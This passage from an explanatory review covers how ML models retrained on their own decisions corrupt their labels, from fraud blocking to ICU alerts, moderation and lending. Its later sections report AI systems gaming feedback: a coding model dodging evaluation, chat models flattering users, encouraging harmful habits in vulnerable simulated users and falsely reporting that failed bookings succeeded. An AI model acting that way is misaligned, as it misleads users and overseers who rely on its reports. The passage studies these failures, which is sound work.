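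Dhama also derives a formula for how long to wait before training on new payments. In all three worked examples, the formula gives a wait of zero days for corrected labels. On day zero, though, no dispute has arrived and g₃ is zero, so the weighting can't work. Dhama suggests estimating the gates from older payments and using the results to label new ones, which would make the newest labels almost entirely predictions.

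### Blocked cases counted as fraud

Dhama's method labels a declined payment with a predicted probability. A cruder practice is to give a fraud label to everything the system blocked. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) call this practice common in fraud detection and test what happens when developers repeat it.

Their data came from more than 500,000 online applications for bank accounts, not from card payments. About 1% were fraudulent. The researchers trained a first model on three months of data with correct labels, then moved forward a month at a time through four rounds. For each later model, the new fraud labels were every application an earlier model had flagged and every fraud it had missed. They set each model's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on these labels, then measured the actual false positive rate on the correct labels.

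Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model with a 5% false positive rate flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. The next training set will have 595 fraud labels for these applications, of which 495 (83%) are false, regardless of how many of the 100 frauds the model caught.

The same labels also hide the problem, because honest applicants whom the first model blocked are now labelled as fraudsters. A second model that blocks similar people therefore appears correct, and the measured false positive rate stays at 5% while the real one rises.

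In the experiment, the real rate for older applicants rose from 8% to 30%. Pombal and colleagues write that rates increased threefold, but they give 15% for younger applicants at both points, so the exact size of the final gap between the age groups is unclear. They do report that the gap widened and that the developer would not have seen this in the noisy labels.

They then tried a common fairness technique, setting a separate threshold for each age group to equalize the measured false positive rates. The real rates still tended to drift apart as false labels accumulated. Dropping older training data seemed to bring the measured and real rates closer together, but it widened the gap between the groups.

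A system that blocks fewer cases would produce fewer false labels. Ant International's system intervenes on 0.5% of payments, so labeling all of those as fraud would add at most 50 false labels per 10,000 payments. The experiment also assumes that nobody reviews the blocked applications. A bank that investigated some of them could correct part of the error.

### Gains from investigators' feedback

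In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, investigators check about 100 of the riskiest alerts a day. The system trains separate models on their feedback and on delayed labels.

Investigations and disputes capture different frauds. Investigators see only payments that already look risky, so a new type of fraud that gets low scores enters the training data weeks later, when cardholders dispute the payments. Fully random checks would avoid this bias, but according to the paper they are impractical. Only about 0.2% of the payments are fraudulent, so 100 random checks a day would find roughly one fraud every five days. Developers also measure such a system by the share of its alerts that turn out to be fraud, which leaves out frauds that nobody investigated.

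Kadam (2024), in *Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation*, measured the benefit of expert feedback for 17 types of model. The study used two datasets, one of 1.25 million online payments, 1.07% of them fraudulent, and one of genuine and fake Yelp reviews. Kadam split the test data into ten chronological parts. After each part, experts scored 150 fraudulent and 150 genuine cases for fraud, and the models could use these scores in later evaluations.

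Feedback raised the average AUC from about 0.63 to 0.67 on the payments, a relative gain of 7.24%, and from about 0.62 to 0.65 on the reviews, a relative gain of 5.32%. On the payments, models that use links between cases, such as a shared phone number, gained 9.06%, while models that treat each case separately gained 3.46%. Passing the experts' scores to linked cases added about another 2% on each dataset.

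Without feedback, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.33 on the payments, which is worse than chance. Reversing its ranking would have raised this to 0.67, a much larger gain than any model got from feedback. This suggests a problem with some of the baselines, though the best models also improved with feedback, from 0.88 to 0.94.

Kadam stored the experts' scores as extra information about each payment, separate from the label that the models learned to predict. The gains therefore show that expert opinions can be useful as inputs, but the study did not test what would happen if they replaced the labels.

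Kadam's method of collecting feedback also avoids most of the difficulties of real disputes. Selecting 150 frauds and 150 genuine payments requires already knowing which are which. A random sample of 300 would contain about three frauds, and a real team would mostly see high-scoring alerts. Kadam doesn't report how often the experts' scores disagreed with the known labels, so the effect of reviewer error is unknown. Because the models scored past payments, a high score never blocked a payment or erased its label, so the test could not have detected the kind of error that built up in Pombal's experiment.

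A live test can avoid the blocking problem if the company is willing to let some fraud through. Han and colleagues compared three models on payments to small and medium-sized merchants. For the first eight weeks, none of the models blocked anything, so every payment could still lead to a chargeback. The 0.5% of payments that the new model ranked as riskiest contained 29.8% of the fraud later recorded, compared with 7.4% for the previous system. In the next ten weeks, with blocking switched on, the value of chargebacks as a share of sales was 28% lower with the new model (95% confidence interval 11% to 42%). For some of those payments, disputes were counted for only 11 days.

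Han and colleagues compared types of model rather than sources of labels, but a company could use the same design to compare a model retrained on disputes with one retrained on investigators' findings.

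## How a model shapes the labels it is retrained on

In the running example, 1,505 wrong removals enter the next training set as violations. A model trained on them will tend to remove more posts of the same kind, and any of those removals that are not overturned will enter the following training set. The model relearns its own mistakes through this feedback loop unless somebody corrects them.

In a hospital, a model can also affect its future labels by changing how patients are treated. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts death and the doctor believes it, the patient may receive only palliative care, which relieves pain without treating the illness, and may die as a result. The hospital then records a death, so the prediction looks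 correct. If the model wrongly predicts survival, the label doesn't change, because the patient dies even with treatment.

### One round of the loop

A follow-up by Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, states the labelling rule formally. In the notation of the running example:

T = 1 if Y = 1

T = 1 with probability p if Y = 0 and D = 1

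T = 0 otherwise

The probability that a false alarm becomes a recorded positive, p, depends mainly on how much clinicians trust the model. If they follow every alarm, p is 1. Overriding a false alarm keeps it from being recorded as a positive.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are truly positive, the model has a false positive rate of 0.2 and clinicians' trust is 0.8. The model raises false alarms for 180 of the 900 negative patients. Clinicians override 36 of these and follow 144, so the retraining labels include 144 false positives as well as the 100 true ones.

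| | True labels | Recorded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Positive patients | 100 (10%) | 244 (24.4%) |
| Negative patients | 900 | 756 |
| Negative patients the model flagged | 180 | 36 |
| **False positive rate** | 20% | 4.8% |

Most of the positive labels (59%) are now wrong, yet the model appears to have improved. If the hospital wants a false positive rate of 20%, the developer will conclude from the recorded labels that the model is too cautious and lower its threshold until it flags 151 of the 756 recorded negatives. It already flags 36 of them, so the lower threshold adds 115 truly negative patients. The model then flags 295 of the 900 truly negative patients, or 33%, while the measured rate is 20%.

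If the developer repeats this on new patients each round, and the model's ranking of patients never changes, the true false positive rate follows a simple formula:

next rate = r + p × (current rate) × (1 − r)

With a target rate r of 0.2 and a trust of 0.8, the true rate climbs from 20% to 33%, then to 41% and 46%, and levels off at 56%. With a trust of 0.5, it levels off at 33%. With complete trust, it keeps climbing towards 100%.

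The AUC stays the same throughout because it depends on how the model ranks patients, not on the threshold. A developer who monitors only the AUC would miss this problem even with perfectly accurate test labels.

### Simulations with intensive-care records

Adam and colleagues tested the loop on MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They used 31,269 stays from 1996 to 2019, about 10% of which ended in death. They treated the recorded outcomes as true, then changed some of them by the rule above to simulate a model in use.

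In one test in the 2020 study, the researchers shuffled the records, trained a logistic regression model on 10% of them and updated it on another 70% in batches. After each update, they reset the threshold to aim for a false positive rate of 0.2. On separate patients with correct labels, the actual false positive rate kept rising over about 50 updates, while the AUC stayed stable. With a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, the AUC fell too. A random forest trained on the first two years and never updated did better than one updated repeatedly within the loop, although updating clearly worked better without the loop.

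The developer's update method also affects how fast the false positive rate rises. The rate rose fastest when each update used only the newest batch and made a single small adjustment. Refitting the model on only the past year of data was also among the worst schemes. The rate rose least when the researchers kept all the data, including the original training set.

The 1,000-patient example suggests why. If the developer keeps 1,000 older patients with correct labels and sets the threshold on both groups together, the actual false positive rate rises to 26% instead of 33% in the first round. The past year's data contain the highest proportion of labels influenced by the model. But earlier research on the same hospital had recommended refitting models on that data because doing so helped them adapt when the hospital changed its records system in 2008. A developer who discards old data to keep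 up with such changes also discards the labels that the model couldn't have affected.

The 2022 study found a similar pattern in a dataset for predicting people's income. Frequent small updates did more damage than occasional large ones when the researchers dropped older data, but not when they kept all of it. On MIMIC-IV, networks with more layers deteriorated faster than logistic regression when the initial false positive rate was 0.2, because they could fit the false labels more closely. At 0.1 there was no clear difference. Standard methods for preventing overfitting slowed the decline considerably.

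The false labels were hard to find afterwards. The researchers tried three detection methods, and on a credit dataset none did better than chance. Unlike random labelling errors, which often look out of place, these false labels occur exactly where the model predicts positives. A cruder method, dropping every new patient the model had flagged, came closest to removing only the false labels. On MIMIC-IV, however, dropping these patients improved the AUC even without a feedback loop, so the method may work less well elsewhere.

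A developer can still look for signs of the loop as a whole. Adam and colleagues suggest comparing the share of recorded positives that the model flagged before and after deployment. If the model in the example catches 80 of the 100 true positives, this share rises from 80% to 92% once the records also include the 144 false positives. A silent trial, in which the model runs but clinicians don't see its predictions, can't reveal the loop because nobody acts on them.

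### Overrides as a brake

In both studies' simulations, the outcome labels become corrupted, and overrides matter only because they prevent some of that corruption. Neither study trains a model on override records. A hospital that also used overrides as labels would add the reviewers' own errors, which these simulations don't include.

Overrides can slow the rise in a model's false positive rate. In the 2020 simulations, the rate rose much more slowly when clinicians followed the model only some of the time. The researchers also set clinicians' trust in the model to one minus its current false positive rate, so that they relied on it less as it got worse. This helped with one type of model but not with the random forest. It also requires clinicians to know the model's false positive rate on correct labels. In the example, they would calculate a reassuring 4.8% from the recorded labels.

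*Monitoring morphometric drift in lifelong learning segmentation of the spinal cord* reports a similar effect of human checking, this time with a model trained on corrections. The model outlines the spinal cord on scans, and its developers normally check the outlines and fix the bad ones before retraining. When they skipped this step, the retrained model underestimated the cord's cross-sectional area on all six types of scan, and its measurements varied more from one type to another.

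How much corrections help also depends on which errors people correct. The 2022 study compared two ways of halving the number of false labels. One model started with a false positive rate of 0.2, and the researchers corrected half of its errors at random. The other had a stricter threshold, which gave it a false positive rate of 0.1, and nobody corrected its errors. Both produced about the same number of false labels at the first update, but the model with random corrections declined much more slowly.

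If a random half of the 180 false alarms in the example receive the correct label, similar patients have conflicting labels, and the model's predicted risk for them falls somewhere in between. A stricter threshold removes only the false alarms with the lowest scores. The 90 patients with the highest scores all receive the wrong label, and few similar patients have correct labels to offset it.

In practice, doctors don't override errors at random. Suppose 90 of the false alarms come from an obvious sensor fault and 90 from a rare condition that few doctors know. If doctors override all the alarms caused by the fault and none caused by the condition, they correct half of the errors, but every patient with the rare condition still gets a false label. Anchoring makes this pattern more likely, since people who have seen the model's answer tend to miss its subtler mistakes. Adam and colleagues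 didn't simulate selective overrides, but their comparison suggests that these would do less to slow the build-up of errors than the same number of random ones.

The running example has an uneven brake too. Successful appeals correct 45% of wrong removals in group A and 4.5% in group B, so p is 0.55 for group A and 0.955 for group B. Suppose users in each group write 20,000 acceptable posts a month, which makes the initial false positive rate 5% in both. The developer resets each group's threshold every month to keep the measured rate at 5%. Leaving aside missed violations and mistaken reversals, the formula gives these true rates:

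| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| After 1 round | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| After 3 rounds | 9.7% | 17.4% |
| After 5 rounds | 10.3% | 23.8% |
| Eventual level | 10.5% | 53.9% |

The measured rate is 5% for both groups after every reset. The calculation assumes that contest rates stay constant and that the model ranks posts in the same order each time, though people might appeal more as removals become less reasonable. But a gap opens between the groups even though the model started out equally accurate for both. Real error rates similarly rose undetected when Pombal and colleagues counted blocked applications as fraud.

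### Correct alerts that look like false alarms

A second feedback loop works in the opposite direction. When a model correctly warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and the doctor treats the patient, who recovers, the record contains an alert with no bad outcome, which looks the same as a false alarm.

| | Error recorded as fact | Prevented outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The model's alert | Wrong | Right |
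| What the clinician does | Follows it | Follows it |
| Outcome without the model | No event | Event |
| Recorded label | Event | No event |
| The model's measured performance | Too good | Too bad |
| The next version | Overestimates risk | Underestimates risk |

The two loops don't reliably cancel out, because they affect different patients. In both cases the clinician follows the alert, so the override record alone can't distinguish them. It does help when the clinician rejected the alert and did nothing, because if the patient then stays well, the alert was probably a false alarm.

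*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) compares the second loop to flu vaccination. A high estimated risk leads to widespread vaccination, flu becomes less common, and a new estimate based on the recent data suggests that people no longer need the vaccine. The paper also describes a risk score that identifies a dangerous drug. Doctors take patients off the drug, fewer of those patients end up in hospital, and a new score trained on the original prescriptions and the later outcomes makes the drug look safer than it is.

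They prove that repeatedly replacing a score in this way can have two long-term results. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors treat everyone with a score above 30%. The first score is 40%, so they treat the whole group. Only 10% have the bad outcome, so the next score is 10% and doctors stop treating. The risk returns to 40%, and the score keeps alternating between 40% and 10%.

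Now suppose doctors respond more gradually and treat a share of the group equal to the score. The score moves from 40% to 28%, then to 32%, and settles at about 31%. That score accurately predicts the group's risk when doctors treat 31% of it. But it no longer describes the risk without treatment, which doctors need to know when deciding whom to treat. Liley and colleagues describe such a score as predicting its own effect.

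These proofs assume that each new score is trained only on the latest round of data and then replaces the old one. Keeping data from before deployment would weaken the effect. Liley and colleagues also suggest setting aside some patients whose doctors never see the score.

### How much damage prevented outcomes do

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this loop with records from two hospital systems. The study later appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. It defines the effective intervention rate as the share of correct alerts that clinicians follow and that prevent the outcome. In one simulation, a model predicted death in intensive care, with its threshold set to catch 90% of deaths.

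At an effective intervention rate of just 5%, one round of retraining reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Specificity, the share of negative patients the model correctly does not flag, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. Performance then roughly stabilised. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as expected if prevented deaths look like false alarms.

That is a large drop for so few changed labels. If 100 of 1,000 patients would have died and the model identifies 90 of them, a rate of 5% changes four or five labels. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for up to 1% of correct negative predictions, on the assumption that some patients would suffer from neglect because the model had classified them as low-risk. That could change about four more labels in the opposite direction, so prevented deaths may not be the only cause of the drop.

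One model can also spoil the labels used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that uses a model to prevent kidney injury and later trains a second model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When use of the first model prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of these deaths disappeared from the labels, and the second model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. The second model's developers might never suspect a feedback loop, because their model had not yet been used.

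Preventing the outcomes a model predicts distorts tests of the model, even if it is never retrained. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated doctors acting on alerts from a published hospital model. The model's measured AUC fell as doctors intervened more often and as treatment worked better, although the model hadn't changed. A hospital that saw this drop might retrain or withdraw a model that was saving lives.

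Ansari and colleagues propose a correction based on the effect of the treatment. For the share of alerts that are correct, it is:

corrected share = observed share − (model's effect on the event rate / share of patients with an alert)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an alert and 30 of them suffer the event, so 30% of the alerts appear correct. If treatment prompted by the alerts prevented another 20 events, the model's effect on the event rate is −0.02. The corrected share is 0.30 + 0.02/0.10, or 50%. In simulations, the method recovered the true performance. With real patients, a hospital must first estimate how many events the treatment prevented, and the estimate will be wrong if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records.

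### CHARTwatch

The best evidence from a working hospital concerns CHARTwatch, which has predicted patient deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, a 2025 poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, describes a review of 100 consecutive alerts that the team carried out before deciding whether to retrain the model. They surveyed clinicians and read patients' charts to estimate how often an alert had prevented a bad outcome.

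Clinicians disagreed with the prediction in 34 cases, agreed in 30 and had already expected the deterioration in 36. Their agreement was associated with what they did next, so an alert was more likely to affect the outcome if the clinician believed it. The researchers then used the hospital's figures to choose realistic settings for a retraining simulation. An effective intervention rate of 10% matched CHARTwatch most closely.

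With realistic settings, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. If every round lowered the AUC by one percentage point, ten rounds would take it from 0.80 to 0.70. The loss per round is far smaller than in Vaid's simulation, even though the intervention rate is twice as high. The two studies used different patients, outcomes and models, so the difference has no single obvious explanation. Colacci and colleagues measured the response to real alerts but simulated the retraining, so the 2% figure comes from a simulation. The intervention rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 100 alerts.

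As a remedy, they also tested retraining without the patients who had an alert but no bad outcome. This may reduce the bias from prevented outcomes, but it also removes the genuine false alarms. The only flagged patients left in the training data are those who deteriorated, so the next version could learn to overestimate the risk for similar patients. This remedy would also make the first loop worse, because it keeps every false alarm that became a recorded event. The 2020 study's remedy, dropping all flagged patients, avoids that problem but leaves the model with less information about high-risk patients.

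*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) listed biased feedback after deployment among the areas where hospitals lacked guidance. A developer needs to know at least which alerts clinicians saw, which they followed and what treatment they gave. Without that information, the same outcome label can be evidence for either loop.

### Retraining when only some cases have labels

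So far every patient has had a recorded outcome, even if it was wrong. In lending, moderation and fraud detection, the model's decision can also determine whether there is a label at all. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies retraining under this condition. Performative prediction is the study of models that change the data they are meant to predict. A model is stable if its developer would choose it again after seeing the data its use produced.

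Earlier work showed that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the data respond only weakly to changes in the model, among other conditions. But that result assumes the developer sees every label. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail when only accepted cases have labels, even if the model has no effect on people's behaviour.

In their counterexample, a lender describes each applicant by one number, x, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. Every applicant would repay a loan. The lender gives each applicant a score of θ × x, where θ can be anything from 0 to a fixed maximum, and accepts those with a score of at least 0. The model turns the score into a probability of repayment, which rises with the score and is 50% at a score of 0.

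With labels for everyone, the best choice is θ = 0, which predicts a 50% chance of repayment for all applicants. This is too low, since they would all repay, but raising θ would lower the prediction for the 90% with x = −1. If the lender starts with any θ above 0, only the applicants with x = 1 get loans. They all repay, so retraining on accepted applicants pushes θ to its maximum. If that maximum is 5, the model gives the rejected 90% less than a 1% chance of repaying, and the lender never finds out that they would all have repaid.

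One retraining has moved the model as far from the right choice as the rules allow. The example relies on an unusually restricted model, in which a single number raises one group's score by as much as it lowers the other's. A more flexible model could predict that everyone repays, and it would learn to do so if it were trained on all the labels. But the accepted applicants' labels would give it no information about the rejected applicants. The proof shows how bad the error can be but doesn't estimate how often lenders would make it.

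As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues replace each missing label with a range of possible repayment probabilities and train the model for the worst case within that range. Similar applicants who got loans in earlier rounds help narrow the range. In a simulated lending market with 400 rounds of retraining, this method came closer than the alternatives to the model trained on all labels. A method that combined predictions with inverse-probability weighting became unstable, probably because a fixed threshold gives rejected applicants no chance of a label.

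The remedy requires an assumption about how quickly repayment rates can change from one kind of applicant to another. Data on accepted applicants can't show whether that assumption holds for rejected ones, so in one experiment the researchers estimated how quickly the rates change from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

### When the loop stays stable

Feedback doesn't always get out of control. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study a dataset that grows each round by m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. They measure bias with a simple statistic, such as the share of images that receive a certain label. If training alone never shifts this statistic by more than δ from its value in the training data, the total shift stays below:

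[(m + k) / m] × δ

The total shift can be at most twice δ if people label half of the new examples, and at most five times δ if they label a fifth.

A small δ is easiest to achieve when the model gives answers in the same proportions as the training labels. Taori and Hashimoto use photos of female healthcare workers that give no clue whether the person is a nurse or a doctor. If two thirds of the labels are "nurse", a model that always picks the likelier answer will call everyone a nurse, and the next dataset will contain a higher share of "nurse" labels. A model that answers "nurse" for a random two thirds of the photos keeps the proportions the same.

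Their experiments included both stable and unstable loops. In an image dataset where half of the pictures were dogs, the share labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even though the model supplied 80% of the new labels. In a second dataset, about 70% of the people in certain activities, such as cooking, were women. The first model already labelled 90% as women, so δ was about 20 points. After 16 rounds, the share labelled as women reached 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Having people label more of the data made little difference when the model exaggerated the pattern so strongly from the start.

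A moderation model is closer to the unstable case. In the running example, 80% of the removed posts break the rules, but the model classifies all of them as violations, and the simple labelling rule records 90% of group A's removals and 99% of group B's as violations. Reviewers label 990 of the 10,000 removals, so (m + k)/m is about 10. Even that generous limit doesn't apply, because Taori and Hashimoto assume that people label a random sample correctly, while here users choose which removals to appeal and reviewers make mistakes.

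Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives another condition for stability. Suppose the average label for a case is:

α × (true signal) + β × (current model's score)

The true signal is the part that doesn't depend on the model, and β measures the strength of the feedback. If β is between −1 and 1, repeated retraining converges to a multiple of the true signal. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, for instance, it converges to the signal itself, and each round removes a fifth of the remaining error. If β is larger than 1, the scores keep growing. The developer can prevent this for any positive β by adding a strong enough penalty for large scores to the training objective.

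If feedback is equally strong for every case, the model ends up ranking cases correctly, though its scores may be too high or too low for a given threshold. The ranking can go wrong if feedback is stronger for some groups than for others. Suppose α is 0.2 for everyone, but β is 0.5 for group A and 0.8 for group B because fewer people in group B appeal. A post from group B then scores 2.5 times as high as a post from group A with the same true signal. The formula also assumes that labels change in proportion to the model's score. But a removal is all or nothing, so a small change in score near the threshold can flip the label. Hardt's guarantee therefore doesn't directly apply to models trained on their own uncontested removals.

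## Learning to avoid appeals instead of errors

If a developer counts successful appeals as mistakes, a model can improve its record without becoming more accurate, because it can make its mistakes in cases that people rarely contest.

### The argument

The worry rests on three premises:

1. Retraining favours the model with the fewest recorded reversals.
2. A mistake becomes a recorded reversal only if someone challenges it and a reviewer agrees.
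3. People contest some kinds of decision much less often than others, and the model's inputs show which kind a case belongs to.

If all three are true, training will tend to push mistakes towards people who don't complain. Training keeps whatever lowers the count, so this can happen without the model planning or intending it.

For a single removal, the expected number of reversals is:

e × c₀ × (1 − b) + (1 − e) × c₁ × a

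Here e is the probability that the removal is wrong, c₀ and c₁ are the contest rates for wrong and right removals, and a and b are the reviewer error rates defined earlier. In the running example this comes to 0.098 for a removal in group A and 0.0098 for one in group B.

Now suppose the next version removes 10,000 posts, all of group B's kind, and its error rate is still 20%. The table compares it with a version that removes the original mix of posts and makes half as many mistakes in each group.

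| | Original model | All removals from group B | Errors halved in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong removals | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 990 | 180 | 770 |
| Reversals | 539 | 98 | 297 |
| **Fall in reversals** | | 82% | 45% |
| **Share of appeals that succeed** | 54.4% | 54.4% | 38.6% |

A dashboard of successful appeals would show an 82% improvement for the model that is no more accurate and only a 45% improvement for the more accurate one. To reach 98 reversals through accuracy alone, the developer would have to cut the error rate in both groups from 20% to about 1.8%.

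The equal error rate is a generous assumption. The original model has probably already removed the clearest violations in group B, so the next 5,000 removals are likely to include more mistakes. Even if all 10,000 removals were wrong, the dashboard would show 450 reversals, still fewer than the original 539.

### Does training really favour fewer reversals?

In reinforcement learning, a model learns to raise a numerical reward. If each reversal lowers the reward, the first premise is true by design. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes how an estimated reward can fit past data well and still be a poor target, because training pushes the model towards answers that the estimate rates too highly. In the running example, those answers would be wrong removals in group B.

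Most of the models in earlier sections learn from labels, and their training objectives don't include reversals. But the simple labelling rule leads the model to estimate a 90.2% chance that a typical removed post from group A breaks the rules and a 99.0% chance for group B, when the true figure is 80% for both. If the developer raises the threshold to 95% to prevent wrongful removals, the new version stops removing such posts from group A but still removes them from group B.

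That calculation assumes the model can't tell wrong removals from right ones within a group. If it can, its estimates for wrong removals would be 55% in group A and 95.5% in group B, with at least 99% for right removals in both. A 95% threshold would then prevent all 1,000 of group A's wrong removals and none of group B's. This would halve the total number of mistakes, but all the remaining ones would affect group B, which rarely appeals. A model that can tell wrong removals from right ones therefore doesn't have to move mistakes from one group to another, but it may correct them only in groups that appeal often.

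The incentive to avoid appeals instead of errors arises when the developer also sets a removal target or penalises missed violations, because otherwise the model could avoid losing appeals by never removing a post. A developer can create the same incentive without retraining by testing several versions and releasing the one with the fewest reversals.

As for the second premise, 44 of the 539 reversals in the example overturned correct removals. This doesn't weaken the argument much, because those reversals also required a challenge. Under the formula, a model can also reduce the number of reversals by making mistakes that reviewers don't recognise. If reviewers uphold 70% of wrong removals in an unfamiliar dialect instead of 10%, reversals of those removals fall by two thirds.

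The third premise is easy to meet. Contest rates differ widely between platforms and types of violation, and a moderation model may be able to use the language of a post or the age of an account in place of a field that identifies the user's group.

### A coding assistant that avoided bad ratings

The clearest documented case in a working product comes from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses. Cursor can release a new version every five hours.

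Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. At first the team discarded training examples with invalid calls. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

Part of the reward also depended on the quality of Composer's edits. Because Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, it learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Some of these questions were useful, but the reward gave the model no reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. The team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

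In both cases the model avoided being judged, which is similar to the argument about appeals, except that Composer changed what it did rather than whom it affected. Jackson and colleagues argue that this sort of trick is harder to sustain with real users than on a benchmark, because users want their work done and will object. That is reasonable where users can see the failure and the system records their objection. But the system recorded no objections for discarded examples, and the problem with clarifying questions showed up in the editing rate rather than in users' objections.

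The feedback still helped. In a live comparison, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. The first figure is better evidence because it doesn't depend on users complaining.

### Chat models trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the third premise most directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a harmful habit and asked for advice. Only 2% of them rewarded encouragement of the habit, and the background text for each user contained hints about their character. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while giving the others sensible advice. It singled out the vulnerable users even when the text didn't describe them as gullible.

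Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. That isn't surprising, since a random sample of 100 conversations would include about two with vulnerable users. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but sometimes improved the test scores.

Another setting looks more like a missed appeal. The user asks the model to book a ticket, the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the failure. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of travelling, which also avoided the bad rating.

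The researchers simulated all the users and wrote them to reward bad answers. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The experiments therefore show that models can learn to find and exploit a small group of users, but not how often this happens with real ones. Williams and colleagues cite a separate study with real evaluators, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead people about factual and coding answers.

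Evidence from products is less specific. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

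The tests before release had the same weakness as the dashboard in the running example. Most automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Several things changed at once, so it is unclear from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings. There is also no sign that the model singled out users who were unlikely to object.

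In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta varied the strength of a single signal, which makes cause and effect clearer. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a response a Love reaction (a heart emoji). Users did this for about 0.1% of messages, and the researchers labelled all the others as negative. A missing reaction therefore counted against a response, whereas in moderation a missing appeal counts in favour of a removal. The reward model gave low scores to some justified refusals because users seldom give refusals a Love reaction.

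The team then trained three chat models that differed only in the weight on this reward. In a live test, the rate of Love reactions rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both models, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. With too much weight on the reward, a model began to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give hearts when they say goodbye, so these lines were an easy way to get more of them.

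*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over different periods instead of one reaction. Developers can then see which behaviour a model is exploiting and penalise the exploitation. The equivalent for appeals would be to track contest rates and later outcomes alongside reversals.

### Sound advice that people resist

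Doctors may override a recommendation that is correct. Singh and colleagues imagine 50 primary care doctors who receive a sound recommendation to start the heart failure drug described earlier. Thirty-five override it because they doubt they can manage the treatment. Because 70% of the doctors preferred referral, a naive learner would rank it above the drug and stop recommending the drug. This effect, called suppression bias, lowers the override rate but deprives patients of a treatment that would have helped them.

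The proposed remedy is to estimate each clinician's skill separately and weight their choices by it. If a skilled doctor counts three times as much as an unskilled one in a simple weighted vote, the 15 skilled doctors who accept the drug outvote the 35 unskilled doctors who refuse it, by 45 to 35.

Much depends on the initial skill scores. If the first version of the model weights all doctors equally, its predictions will follow the majority. It will then predict the 35 refusals well, which will raise those doctors' skill scores and give them more influence. To avoid this, Singh and colleagues start with treatment guidelines and base the first skill scores on credentials, experience and specialty. But they also weight all overrides equally for the first four to eight weeks, when the model could learn the wrong pattern.

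A separate skill estimate also lets the software help a hesitant doctor instead of dropping the advice. It might show that the patient's kidney function and potassium are within the safe range and suggest a dose and a date for the next blood test. If this works, overrides fall because more doctors can carry out the treatment. To tell this apart from suppression, the developer can check whether recommendations are drifting towards simpler actions.

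Once a system stops making a recommendation, nobody can override it, and the records show no sign of a problem. Singh and colleagues describe clinicians whose organisation has trained them to refer too few patients to cardiologists. The system learns to suggest fewer referrals, override rates stay low, and patients who needed a cardiologist get worse without anyone connecting this to the missing advice. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping a list of what the system has stopped suggesting and occasionally testing those suggestions on held-out cases.

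### UnitedHealthcare and the prediction of appeals

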